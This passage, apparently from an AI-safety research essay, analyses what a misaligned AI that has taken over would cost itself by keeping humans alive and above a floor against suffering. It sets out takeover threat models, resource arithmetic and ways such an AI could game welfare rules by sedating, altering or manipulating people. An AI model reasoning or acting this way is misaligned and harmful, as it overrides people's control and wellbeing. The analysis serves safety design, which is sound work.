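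An AI that had no use for people except as leverage might kill them once the bargaining was over. A survival guarantee would forbid this, which would keep them alive as potential hostages.

### A long conflict

How people fare may also depend on how strong the AI is when it turns on them. The LessWrong argument that a weaker AI would use humans the way farmers use chickens has a companion argument about the takeover. An AI with overwhelming technology could kill everyone in hours or days, before most people understood what was happening, but one barely strong enough to win would have to fight a longer, cruder war.

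Suffering would then be worst at middling levels of capability. An AI in this range wins slowly, needs human labor in the meantime, and has to use actual people to satisfy any odd preferences about people, because it can't yet build substitutes. A weaker AI loses, and a much stronger one wins quickly. If alignment is going to fail, it would be better for it to fail later, when the AI is more capable than this.

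The argument assumes that the AI wins. A failed rebellion by a weak AI could do a great deal of good by warning everyone, and that might outweigh the suffering a successful one would cause. The dangerous period might also be short, since an AI that had beaten humanity would probably keep improving itself. And the substitutes a stronger AI built in place of humans might also be able to suffer.

Greenblatt agrees that less powerful AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. He doesn't expect every takeover to be bloody, since human coups often kill few people and an AI might do better by gathering power slowly. When a reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

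A terrible war could contribute to bad survival by leaving people in camps and factories when it ends. An AI without a survival guarantee might then kill them as soon as it could replace them, but an AI with one would have to keep them alive, whatever their condition. A terrible war that ended in extinction would be worse than a quick extinction, but it wouldn't be a case of bad survival.

### Which target is narrower?

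Many people who worry about AI takeover still think that futures worse than death are too unlikely to deserve much attention. Their best argument is that a hell is as hard to specify as a utopia, since both require a precise description of what matters to people and differ only in whether the AI promotes or opposes it. Developers with the skill to build either would choose the utopia, while those without it would get an AI with more or less random goals, which would kill everyone quickly.

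Developers train AIs on human writing and give them tasks that involve people, so even goals that go wrong may well have something to do with people. A rough calculation makes the argument against this look overwhelming, but it treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all describable goals. If it takes at least 200 bits of information to specify a goal involving conscious human minds, and each additional bit halves the chance that an AI would have that goal, the chance is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

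The argument also applies mainly to the worst possible hell. A life can be worse than death without anyone having designed it that way. Sotala and Gloor appeal to the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that many things have to go right for success, while a single failure can spoil it. They also cite research suggesting that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. But they mention a survey in which people living in slums were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, and found joy in their children, marriages and prayers. This suggests that ordinary human lives can remain satisfying even when quite a few things go wrong.

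*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* says there is a vast space of futures in which humanity survives but does not flourish. Soares's list of distortions and the freedom a survival guarantee leaves an AI both support this. But a large set of possible futures can still be unlikely, and much of this one lies above the benchmark. The essay concedes that suffering on this scale is less likely than extinction. Soares likewise expects that most ways of caring about humans would, at the extremes, leave no humans around.

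That last point is reassuring only while the AI is free to kill people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of takeovers would end in quick extinction, 8% in tolerable survival and 2% in survival worse than death. With a working survival guarantee, the 90% would have to end some other way. If they divide in the same proportions as the rest, the chance of survival worse than death rises from 2% to 20%. The figure might be lower if most of the AIs that would have killed everyone choose shelters or leave the Earth alone, but it could also be higher, since those AIs cared least about people to begin with. So someone can believe that bad survival is very unlikely today and still think that a survival guarantee would make it a serious risk.

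To support Dai's worry, someone would need to show that ordinary training produces cruel or domineering preferences about as readily as kind ones, or that kind preferences tend to become harmful when an AI has more options. Experiments on competitive training could test part of this now. Christiano and Greenblatt would need evidence that an AI's concern for people continues to follow what those people want when nobody can correct it, which is much harder to test. They would also need an estimate of how survivors would live, in addition to the existing estimates of how many there would be. Soares has made a reasonable case that only a narrow range of futures would be good. He would need a separate argument to show that survivors would be better off dead, because most futures outside that range leave people either dead or merely worse off than they could have been.

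## What a floor would cost the AI

In many scenarios where humanity would otherwise go extinct quickly, a survival guarantee could instead leave people with lives worse than death. A floor against suffering is meant to prevent that. If the AI had to give up almost nothing to maintain a floor, even slight concern for people might be enough for it to provide one.

### The cost of waiting

An AI that has taken over and wants to spread through space will eventually have plenty of matter and energy, but it loses something by waiting. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats delay as the main drawback, for the AI, of sparing people. The AI could build at full speed until it had the capacity to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, then resume. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact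 would require more building in space, which he expects to add less than three years and probably less than one. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, provides a way to convert these delays into resources. The region that anyone starting from Earth could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is roughly

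3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord puts the share of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay at about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. The share is much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.6 billionths | 9 |
| 1 year | 0.2 billionths | 3 |
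| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 0.25 |
| 1 week | 4 trillionths | 0.06 |
| 2 days | 1 trillionth | 0.02 |

These figures support Greenblatt's estimate that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. They give less support to his estimate of perhaps a trillionth for keeping people only as uploads. He expects most of that share to be lost to the time it takes to gather people and scan their brains, and a trillionth allows about two days to do this for 8 billion people. If it took a month, uploads would use about as much as shelters, which is still a tiny share of the AI's resources.

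The AI might not lose by waiting. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster.

### Decent lives compared with bare survival

Keeping people alive accounts for most of the burden on the AI. An AI with a survival guarantee already has to limit its plans to accommodate people, so the floor adds only the difference in burden between the easiest way to keep them alive and the easiest way that also meets the floor. If permanent sedation would satisfy the floor, that difference could be close to zero. It would be larger if the floor required a decent waking life.

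Energy is the easiest part to calculate. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose that a decent life takes 10 kilowatts per person, more than six times what humanity uses per head today. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so for 8 billion people:

Bare survival: 8 × 10⁹ × 100 W = 8 × 10¹¹ W, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output

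Decent life: 8 × 10⁹ × 10,000 W = 8 × 10¹³ W, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output

A decent life takes a hundred times as much energy as bare survival, but providing it for everyone would add only about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. These figures are rough. The 100 watts for survival, for example, is what a body burns, and growing that much food takes far more light. But even if a decent life took a thousand times as much energy as assumed, everyone together would use less than half of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. At least 10²¹ stars are within reach, and by Ord's estimate thousands more become unreachable with each second of delay, so in the long run the energy would make almost no difference to the AI.

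Guards would add little to the resources required. Finnveden writes in Forethought's list of projects that a surveillance system to stop humans from competing with AIs could probably use few resources and interfere little with the humans' happiness. In the discussion under Soares's essay, Carl Shulman imagined several superintelligent police AIs for every human, which could also run the habitat. He thought their upkeep would not be large compared with the energy human bodies use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that the necessary infrastructure would take only a fraction of the resources already set aside for humanity.

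The floor would be a heavier burden early on. Ten kilowatts each comes to 80 trillion watts, nearly seven times what all of civilization uses now, so an AI that had just taken over couldn't supply it. Suppose the AI's power capacity *P* doubles every *T* months, people use a constant amount *c*, and growth depends on whatever is left. Supplying them then sets the AI back by

*T* × log₂(*P* / (*P* − *c*))

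Suppose *T* is one month. If the AI has to start when *P* is only twice *c*, it loses a month. If it waits less than six months more, until *P* is a hundred times *c*, it loses about 11 hours. Greenblatt's picture allows for such a wait, since the AI could upgrade the shelters as its industry grew. A floor that tolerated half a year of crowding would therefore set the AI back far less than one that applied from the first day. Even the strict version would take only about 17 trillionths of a patient AI's resources.

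### From affordable to paid

Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take very little of the AI's energy. Earth takes up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, could give up the same share by sending someone $77. Being able to spare the money gives him no reason to send it.

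Trade wouldn't necessarily give the AI a reason to keep humans alive. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that the law assumes both countries will continue to exist. Once there were cars, the work of some horses was worth less than the hay they ate, and their owners could do better by sending them to a glue factory. To be worth keeping for trade, humans would likewise have to produce more from the Earth's sunlight than the AI could.

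Critics answered that Arnault does give money to charity, and that people would only be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had. One suggested another comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns $77 a year and builds it into a fortune, and the founder asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Many rich people would agree to that. This comparison makes a little generosity easier to imagine, but it still relies on Arnault caring about the founder. Yudkowsky's point is only that someone has to make the AI care.

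It still matters that a floor would take few resources, because an AI could then provide one while caring only slightly about how well people live. But it would have to care about that separately from whether they survive. Suppose an AI would spend a billionth of its resources to keep people alive and nothing to make their lives better. It would accept a month's delay to build shelters but refuse the energy to make them decent, even though the energy would take far less of its resources. Developers can't assume that an AI willing to keep people alive will also provide the little extra that a decent life requires.

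### Relative and absolute caring

A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. One critic argued that this undermines Greenblatt's whole case, because a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars and an AI could do an enormous amount with them. The critic compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly prefers a world with humans might likewise use every galaxy for something it likes more.

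Another reader of the Redwood notes roughly estimated that the matter needed to keep one person minimally comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would in 3 billion years.

The disagreement is about what "caring a little" means. Let an AI value each galaxy it uses at 1, and let *h* be the value it places on people living decently. It will accept a delay only if *h* is greater than the number of galaxies lost. If its caring is *relative*, *h* is a fixed share of everything it could have. A share of one billionth gives an *h* of 20, which is enough for it to accept every delay in the table. If its caring is *absolute*, *h* stays the same however much the AI owns. An AI with an *h* of 0.01 would give up a billion stars for people to live decently, but it wouldn't accept a delay of even two days.

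Greenblatt replied that he had meant the relative kind. He defined a small motivation as an AI's willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it actually has to choose. He agreed that the size of the universe would outweigh a weaker preference, and that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor the people who were there first. But he thought relative caring was quite natural. Even fairly utilitarian people, he suggested, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species that they could leave alone while giving up so little. The exchange ended with the critic replying that this described humans well, along with minds made up of many competing parts, but fitted badly with a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape its behavior.

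Nobody knows which kind of caring training would produce. Greenblatt's conclusion follows from the motivation he defines, but his definition doesn't establish how often AIs would have that motivation.

The distinction matters less for the floor than for survival, because one part in 5 trillion of a single star is small even in absolute terms. The AI with an *h* of 0.01 would let everyone die rather than wait two days, but if a survival guarantee already forced it to keep people alive, it would willingly use the energy to house them well. It would refuse only a floor that slowed it down, such as one that required decent conditions from the first day.

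### Impatience and races

All of these figures are for a patient AI with no rivals. An AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, as an investor might, loses about 0.4% of everything it values by waiting a month. That is more than 200 million times what a patient AI loses in the same month, and an AI that gives humans only a trillionth or a billionth of its concern would not care enough to accept it. Finnveden mentions a related exception, an AI that cares a great deal about what happens on Earth in the next few years. The size of the universe is irrelevant for such an AI, because humans are living on the resources it wants.

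Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are less of a problem than this suggests, for two reasons. They have less to gain from a takeover, since much of what they want may have lost its value by the time they win. They are also more likely to accept deals with humans beforehand.

An AI could lose much more by pausing if it has a rival. Christiano points out that going a few days faster hardly increases the total resources available, but it can let one AI take a much larger share of them. Suppose two equally matched AIs double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, its rival ends up twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of everything, which is about ten billion times what it would lose from the same pause without a rival.

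In a race, giving people decent lives can also reduce an AI's final share far more than just keeping them alive. If an AI with 800 trillion watts has to supply 10 kilowatts per person, a tenth of its capacity goes to people, and its final share falls from 50% to about 47%. At 100 watts per person, the share barely changes. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore keep them alive through the race but leave them in miserable conditions until it was over.

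The AIs could avoid these losses by agreeing that they will all wait or all contribute to the upkeep. Greenblatt lists races as an exception only where the AIs can't coordinate. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But if the AIs race without an agreement, a developer who manages to instill a floor in one of them puts it at a disadvantage against those without a floor.

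Even a patient AI with no rivals might never get around to something so minor. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never handle extremely small priorities well when these are unlike everything else they do. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect possible but unlikely. A floor seems more likely to be neglected than survival, since an AI can check whether people are alive much more easily than whether each of them is all right.

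### Who the floor protects

For humans now alive, a floor against suffering forbids very little that a powerful AI would want to do. In the early months, it might rule out forced labor or painful experiments that would speed up the AI's expansion. But even if abusing people would have saved a month, a patient AI that refrained would lose only 17 trillionths of what it could otherwise gain. Once it can build substitutes for people, it has little left to gain from them.

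Extending the floor to descendants can take far more resources, depending on how many descendants there are. At 10 kilowatts each, the Sun could support about 4 × 10²² people. A human population growing by 1% a year would reach that number in about 2,900 years. An AI could use fewer resources by limiting births, and a floor gives it a small incentive to do so because it must provide more for each person. A floor on its own requires nothing if nobody is alive, so it must accompany a survival guarantee or some other protection against killing.

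The resources a floor requires increase most when it protects every mind the AI runs, including its digital workers and the inhabitants of its simulations, and they then grow with the AI's whole civilization. If a tenth of the AI's computing went to minds that could suffer, and versions incapable of suffering were 5% less efficient, the floor would take 0.5% of its computing, five million times the billionth that might preserve the Earth. If designing its workers to avoid suffering made its spacecraft 0.1% slower, the AI could reach about 0.3% fewer galaxies, or 60 million, because the volume within reach depends on the cube of the speed.

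Gloor gives one of the few published figures for how much an AI might give up to reduce suffering. In his example, an AI wants to create happy simulated minds but also cooperates with people whose priority is reducing suffering. It could use algorithms less prone to suffering when it colonizes space, or run fewer and less detailed simulations of evolution. Gloor suggests that this might prevent most of the suffering the AI would cause along the way, while giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy simulations. He offers the 15% only as an example of a loss that "isn't very high". The figure is also for preventing most of the suffering, whereas a strict floor would require the AI to prevent all suffering below the stated level, and preventing the last of it could require giving up the most.

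Giving up 15% may be reasonable for an AI like this, which already prefers less suffering, but a misaligned AI that gives suffering only a billionth of the weight in its decisions would not accept it. The 15% figure could also be much too high. If suffering doesn't make workers more productive, which is disputed, an AI could protect every mind with little more than the resources needed to check its designs. The resources needed for a universal floor therefore depend on how minds work, unlike those needed to feed 8 billion people.

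It also depends on what else the AI wants to do with its resources. Like the AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip, an AI that learns to hack its own reward signal would have plenty of resources to spare for harmful research. It needs few to keep the signal at its maximum, but Gloor warns that it might still take over and colonize other galaxies to protect itself.

Such an AI could give up most of its harmful simulations with almost no loss, so even a slight aversion to suffering might stop it from running them. Gloor adds that such an AI may be easier to compromise with than one that always wants more. A slight aversion would not be enough if protecting the signal took absolute priority, because the AI would then run any simulation that made the signal even a little safer.

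## Whether a floor can be defined without a theory of welfare

For people now alive, a patient AI would give up very little to maintain a floor against suffering. Developers would still have to work out what the floor requires. In symbols it looks simple:

*w*ᵢ ≥ *L* for every protected being *i*

Here *w*ᵢ is how well the life of being *i* is going, and *L* is the lowest level the floor allows. Measuring *w* seems to require a theory of welfare, an account of what makes a life go well or badly for the one living it, and philosophers have argued about that since Plato. But a floor may need only a small part of such a theory, a part that nearly everyone already accepts.

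### An empty world satisfies the floor

If nobody exists, nobody's life is below *L*, so a floor alone permits painless extinction. In 1958, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* raised a similar problem for the philosopher Karl Popper's suggestion to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Anyone whose only aim is to minimize suffering would therefore have a duty to use it, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

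Popper had also proposed principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, later argued in *Negative utilitarianism* that charitable readers should not attribute the view under attack to Popper. The objection still works against anyone who does hold that view.

A floor is weaker than a duty to minimize suffering. It gives an AI no reason either to kill people whose lives are above *L* or to keep them alive. In the earlier table of options, the research colony had a net cost of −5 and killing everyone had a net cost of 0. A floor rules out the colony, and every other way of keeping people alive has a net cost above 0, so the AI kills everyone. Someone worried only about futures worse than extinction would consider this an improvement, because the same AI without a floor would have run the colony.

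Smart thought that counting happiness as well as suffering would solve the problem, since killing people destroys whatever they would have enjoyed. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) replies that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar flaw. It implies that, even in a paradise with no suffering, it would be right to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings. An AI that could build happier minds would have this option. A better measure of welfare would only make it more precise about whom to replace, while a rule against killing would protect the people already living.

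A floor therefore has to be combined with a survival guarantee. The guarantee should preferably protect particular people, because a minimum headcount would still let an AI painlessly kill people as long as the minimum number survived.

### Three clauses and what they assume

Suppose an AI must guarantee humanity's survival, and developers add clauses one at a time to a floor against suffering. Assume that life in the crowded shelter counts as severe suffering unless the AI alters the residents. After each addition, the AI still picks the option that uses the fewest resources among those the rules allow.

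| Rules in force, along with survival | What the AI chooses | Net cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Research colony with painful experiments | −5 |
| No severe suffering | Permanent sedation | 2 |
| No severe suffering, and people must be awake | Crowded shelter, with humans altered to be content | 12 |
| Both of these, and no alteration without consent | Decent enclosed habitat | 100 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three families of theories that could justify these clauses. Hedonism defines well-being as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theories define it as getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better in a way that neither pleasure nor satisfied desire fully explains.

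Developers could adopt a clause banning severe suffering without deciding which family of welfare theories is right, because the main families all count agony as bad. Agony is painful, nearly everyone in agony wants it to stop, and it ruins most of the things that anyone would list as good for a person.

A permanently sedated person doesn't suffer, so a requirement that people be awake has to rest on the idea that a life must also contain something good. Hedonists can say that the person misses out on pleasure, and desire theorists can say that the person's plans go unfulfilled. Both can agree that sedation is a loss, but once developers add this requirement, the floor no longer concerns only suffering.

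The families differ on alteration. A hedonist has little reason to object if the altered residents are cheerful. Anyone who does object has to think that people can lose something important without feeling or minding the loss. Robert Nozick tested this idea with an imagined "experience machine" that would give a person any experiences they found valuable, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as to feel that they have done them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on the strength of this one example, so a developer who bans alteration relies on a claim that philosophers still dispute.

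Developers could avoid choosing by requiring every life to be acceptable according to all three families of theories. The decent habitat would probably pass, and it takes only 88 more units than altering people. Because a generous floor would take so little of an AI's resources, developers have less need to find out which theory is correct. They would still have to describe all three families well enough for an AI to apply them.

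### Four kinds of floor

The clauses in the table mix several kinds of standard. A floor could instead use only one: how people feel, what they want, whether they have everything on a list, or what they agree to.

| Kind of floor | Painful experiments | Permanent sedation | Altered, contented humans | Decent habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Preference | Forbids, unless the AI makes people want them | Forbids only if earlier wishes count | Forbids only if earlier wishes count | Allows if people don't mind the confinement |
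| Listed conditions | Depends on the wording | Forbids if the list includes activity | Forbids if the list includes unaltered minds | Allows if the list omits freedom to leave |
| Consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent |

### Experience

A floor on experience comes closest to what most people mean by preventing suffering, but an AI can meet it by changing the person without improving their conditions.

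People already argue about whether to alter farm animals so that they suffer less. *Animal Morality* describes how breeders accidentally produced a strain of blind chickens that showed fewer signs of distress when crowded. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, argued that engineers might soon be able to create livestock with little or no capacity to suffer. If suffering is the only harm, creating such animals should be welcome, but it strikes many people as wrong.

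In *Public attitudes toward the use of technology*, Ryan and Weary (2023) measured this reaction among 747 adults in the United States and Canada. Each participant judged one proposal on a scale from 1, "very wrong to do", to 7, "very right to do". The average rating was 2.5 for blind chickens, 2.6 for animals engineered to feel nothing, and 3.7 for meat grown without animals. Unfeeling animals and cultured meat would both provide meat without suffering, so participants evidently cared about something else as well. Ryan and Weary suggest that participants may have minded that the animals couldn't feel pleasure either.

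These scores don't show that altering an animal makes it worse off. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* separates the question of whether intensive egg farming is acceptable from whether blind hens would be an improvement while it continues. Some of Ryan and Weary's participants objected to having to choose between bad options. Altered humans might likewise be better off than unaltered humans in the same crowded shelter, but that wouldn't justify the shelter.

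*Animal Morality* gives a better reason to object to the alteration itself, which is that an animal that can't feel distress can't feel sympathy. An altered person presumably couldn't grieve for a friend or worry about a child. An AI that removed the capacity to suffer could also remove much of what people value.

Drugs could achieve a similar result without any engineering. In *Palliative Farming*, Moen and Devolder (2022) argue for exploring the use of painkillers and sedatives on factory-farmed animals. Broiler chickens live so briefly that, as with dying patients, relieving their distress may matter more than avoiding dependence. Moen and Devolder also support better living conditions, but they expect reform to be slow, while common drugs of this kind cost less than seven cents per human dose. Although compassion motivates them, they consider drugs partly because drugs are cheap, and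 an AI that only wanted to meet a floor on experience would reach the same conclusion much faster.

### Preference

A floor on preferences requires an AI to satisfy people's wishes to some minimum degree. Nobody has to tell the AI what is good about friendship or privacy, because it can observe that people want them. Economists measure welfare by preferences for a similar reason. But an AI could also meet this floor by changing what people want.

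The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that causes a strong craving for itself every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, going without it causes severe suffering, and the supply is free and unlimited. A person who starts taking it will have one more satisfied desire every day, but has no reason to start. If a floor counted satisfied desires, an AI could meet it by implanting easily satisfied cravings.

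Russell's worry that machines would mold people's preferences already applies in a mild form. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research showing that content recommendation systems gain an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. A floor on preferences would give an AI the same incentive. In the table, making people want the crowded shelter costs 12, while building what they originally wanted costs 100. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if interaction with a system shapes people's preferences, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimize.

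Preferences can also shrink without anyone intending it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives would be like, so he stays. Children born in an enclosed habitat would be in a similar position, and their contentment would be weak evidence that the habitat was good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which draws on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing. Flourishing requires commitments that people hold with good information, endorse on reflection and remain able to revise.

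One repair is to count only what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls imagined a counterexample in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. It is hard to believe that this is the best life for her, but we can define a floor without settling that. Her life may waste her talent, but it is not worse than death, and a floor only has to classify lives near the bottom correctly.

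Another repair is to use the wishes people had before the AI influenced them. This protects adults from having their wishes changed by the AI, but it ties them to wishes they might have outgrown, and it can't help children born after the takeover, who have no such wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) connects the choice of objective to the unsettled philosophical questions of what welfare is for a self that changes and which changes are legitimate. Without answers to these questions, an AI has no principled way to tell education from conditioning.

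### Lists of conditions

A list would spare the AI from having to infer people's mental states. Human rights law has one for the worst treatment. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering, intentionally inflicted for purposes such as obtaining information, punishing or intimidating. The definition covers only pain or suffering that a public official inflicts, instigates or at least acquiesces in, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

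An AI that read the Convention's definition of torture literally would find several ways around it. Letting people starve through indifference isn't intentional infliction. Pain that is a by-product of an experiment may not serve the kind of purpose the definition requires. After a takeover there might be no public officials, or the AI might write the laws that determine which sanctions are lawful. The Convention also requires governments to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" that falls short of torture, but it doesn't define those words, and this duty also applies only when public officials are involved.

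It would be unfair to call these drafting errors, because the Convention sets out what governments must prevent and punish and was not written as a minimum standard for life under an AI. A short definition is enough because the people who interpret it, national judges and the Convention's committee of ten experts "of high moral standing", already understand cruelty. A floor should copy the Convention's rule that no emergency, including war, can justify torture.

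People have tried for longer to write down minimum conditions for the welfare of farm animals. According to *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*, the earliest version of the "Five Freedoms" required only that an animal be able to turn around, stand up, lie down, scratch and stretch its limbs. By the 1990s they had become freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; and from fear and distress; and freedom to express normal behavior.

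Mellor (2016) points out in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* that no living animal could be completely free of hunger, thirst and pain. These feelings drive animals to eat, drink and avoid injury, and without them animals would die. Good care can neutralize them only for a time. John Webster, who gave the Five Freedoms their modern form, meant "as free as possible from", but people who repeated the list often left that qualification out. Leaving it out of a floor against suffering could be disastrous, because an AI that had to keep people alive and absolutely free of hunger and pain could do so only by sedating or altering them.

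Mellor also objects that removing everything bad brings an animal only to neutral, whereas a life worth living also needs good experiences. *Animal Welfare*, a 2016 reply to Mellor, concedes this point but defends the Freedoms because they describe outcomes for the animal. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026), in *Updating the Five Provisions*, likewise distinguish the care people provide from the welfare the animal experiences. An AI could easily check a list of provisions, such as ten kilowatts of power and a private room for each person, but someone with all of them could still be terrified or desperately lonely. A list of outcomes would catch this, but the AI would then have to judge how people feel.

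The animal lists have also grown. Littlewood and colleagues rename one category of care from "Appropriate Behaviour" to "Appropriate Choices", and count a choice only if the options lead to different results and are neither trivial nor impossibly hard. Webster independently changed the freedom to behave naturally into "Freedom of choice". Standards that first required room to stretch now include control over one's own life, so they seem to be changing from a minimum into a theory of the good life.

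That reading is somewhat unfair, because the goal changed too. Littlewood and colleagues want animals to have a *good* life, which they place at the top of a scale that starts with a life not worth living. A floor could be set much lower. A person can be better off alive than dead without well-calibrated challenges, although people will disagree about whether that holds for a life with no real choices.

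### Consent and the right to refuse continued life

A floor based on consent would leave the judgment to each person. An AI could place people in a condition only if they agreed, and it could not force continued life on anyone who, after careful reflection, refused it. This closely matches the definition of a state worse than death. If it worked perfectly, no competent adult would have to remain in a condition they considered worse than death, and the floor would not need a theory of welfare.

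Consent means little if the only alternative is dying. An AI could offer everyone a crowded shelter, and most people might accept it to survive. The floor would therefore need to give people who refuse an offer a decent alternative, and describing that alternative again requires a list of conditions.

The right to refuse continued life would also give an AI reasons to manipulate people. Suppose the survival guarantee protects *n* people and many more are alive. Each person who refuses saves the AI some resources, so it gains if people come to feel that their lives are hopeless. Once only *n* people are left, it gains instead by preventing anyone from refusing, or by raising children who would never think of refusing. A rule against influencing the decision would need to define influence, and any conversation about someone's future might qualify.

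Passing despair is an even more serious danger. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a boy who briefly wants to die because his mother won't let him go to a nightclub, though he would obviously be better off living. Many people who want to die recover, often with help, and are glad to be alive. People also misjudge how they will feel about a drastic change in their circumstances, as the reports of locked-in patients suggest, so a decision soon after a takeover would be especially unreliable. Any acceptable version of this right would require the AI to fix whatever was making life unbearable, offer treatment and company, and wait a long time. It would also require independent people to confirm that the decision was informed and settled, and there might not be any under an AI's rule.

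A long wait is right for someone whose despair will pass, but it would be terrible for someone in agony that the AI was causing. So the right to refuse can't replace a direct ban on severe suffering. That ban has to come first and apply without anyone asking for it.

Young children, animals and many people with severe dementia can't consent to their living conditions or compare life with death, and nobody consents to being born. Parents usually decide for children, but an AI could pressure the parents, so for years after each birth the floor would have to rely on a standard other than consent. Even among adults, a lack of refusals wouldn't prove that their lives were good, since a parent might endure almost anything to stay with a child.

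### Questions that every version leaves open

All of these floors need some way to combine *intensity* and *duration*. Suppose someone lives for 79 years at a welfare level of +2 and spends one year under torture at −50. The average is

(79 × 2 − 50) / 80 = 1.35

A floor on average welfare would permit the year of torture, but a floor that applied to every moment would forbid most births and much surgery. An intermediate rule, such as no more than 30 days of severe pain at a stretch, would let an AI inflict such pain for 30 days, pause briefly, and start again. A limit on the lifetime total would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide how many days of moderate pain are as bad as one day of agony.

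Philosophers disagree about whether such exchange rates always exist. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure and pain by intensity and duration, which implies that a long enough life as a contented oyster would be better than a full human life. Many people would choose the human life no matter how long the oyster lived. Someone could also think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as torture. A floor can avoid part of this dispute by setting separate limits for different intensities of suffering, though choosing the limits would still require judgment.

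The floor must also specify whose suffering counts. If it protects only humans, it needs a definition of "human" that covers uploads and altered descendants. Extending it to everything that can suffer requires a theory of which things can suffer, and an AI would benefit from a theory under which its own workers cannot suffer.

Finally, developers would have to choose a *tolerated risk*. Suppose each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of falling below the floor, independently of everyone else. With 8 billion people, the expected number of breaches is 8 per year, and the chance of a year with none is

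*e*⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03%

With 10,000 people, the chance of a year with no breaches is about 99.999%. An AI that had to be nearly certain of avoiding every breach would have a reason to keep as few people as its survival guarantee allowed, and to sedate them. It would resemble Smart's ruler, except that it would have to keep the guaranteed minimum number of people alive. Tolerating some risk removes this incentive, but at a tolerated risk of one in a million per person per year, about 8,000 people out of 8 billion would fall below the floor each year.

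### Whether avoiding the worst is easier

Gloor argues that avoiding a subset of outcomes is easier than aiming for "one highly specific outcome", and expects people with very different values to support avoiding them. Even Smart granted that people agree more readily about evils than about goods. The theories of welfare likewise agree that torture is bad but disagree about whether altered, contented humans are well off.

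The opposing view is that each fix for a bad outcome recreates the original problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. Each time they block an option, the AI picks the most similar one left. It plans to give people heroin, and when they penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they ban forcing any such drug on people, it considers paying humans to do it, then advertising the drugs so that people want them. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering brains to produce their own opiates.

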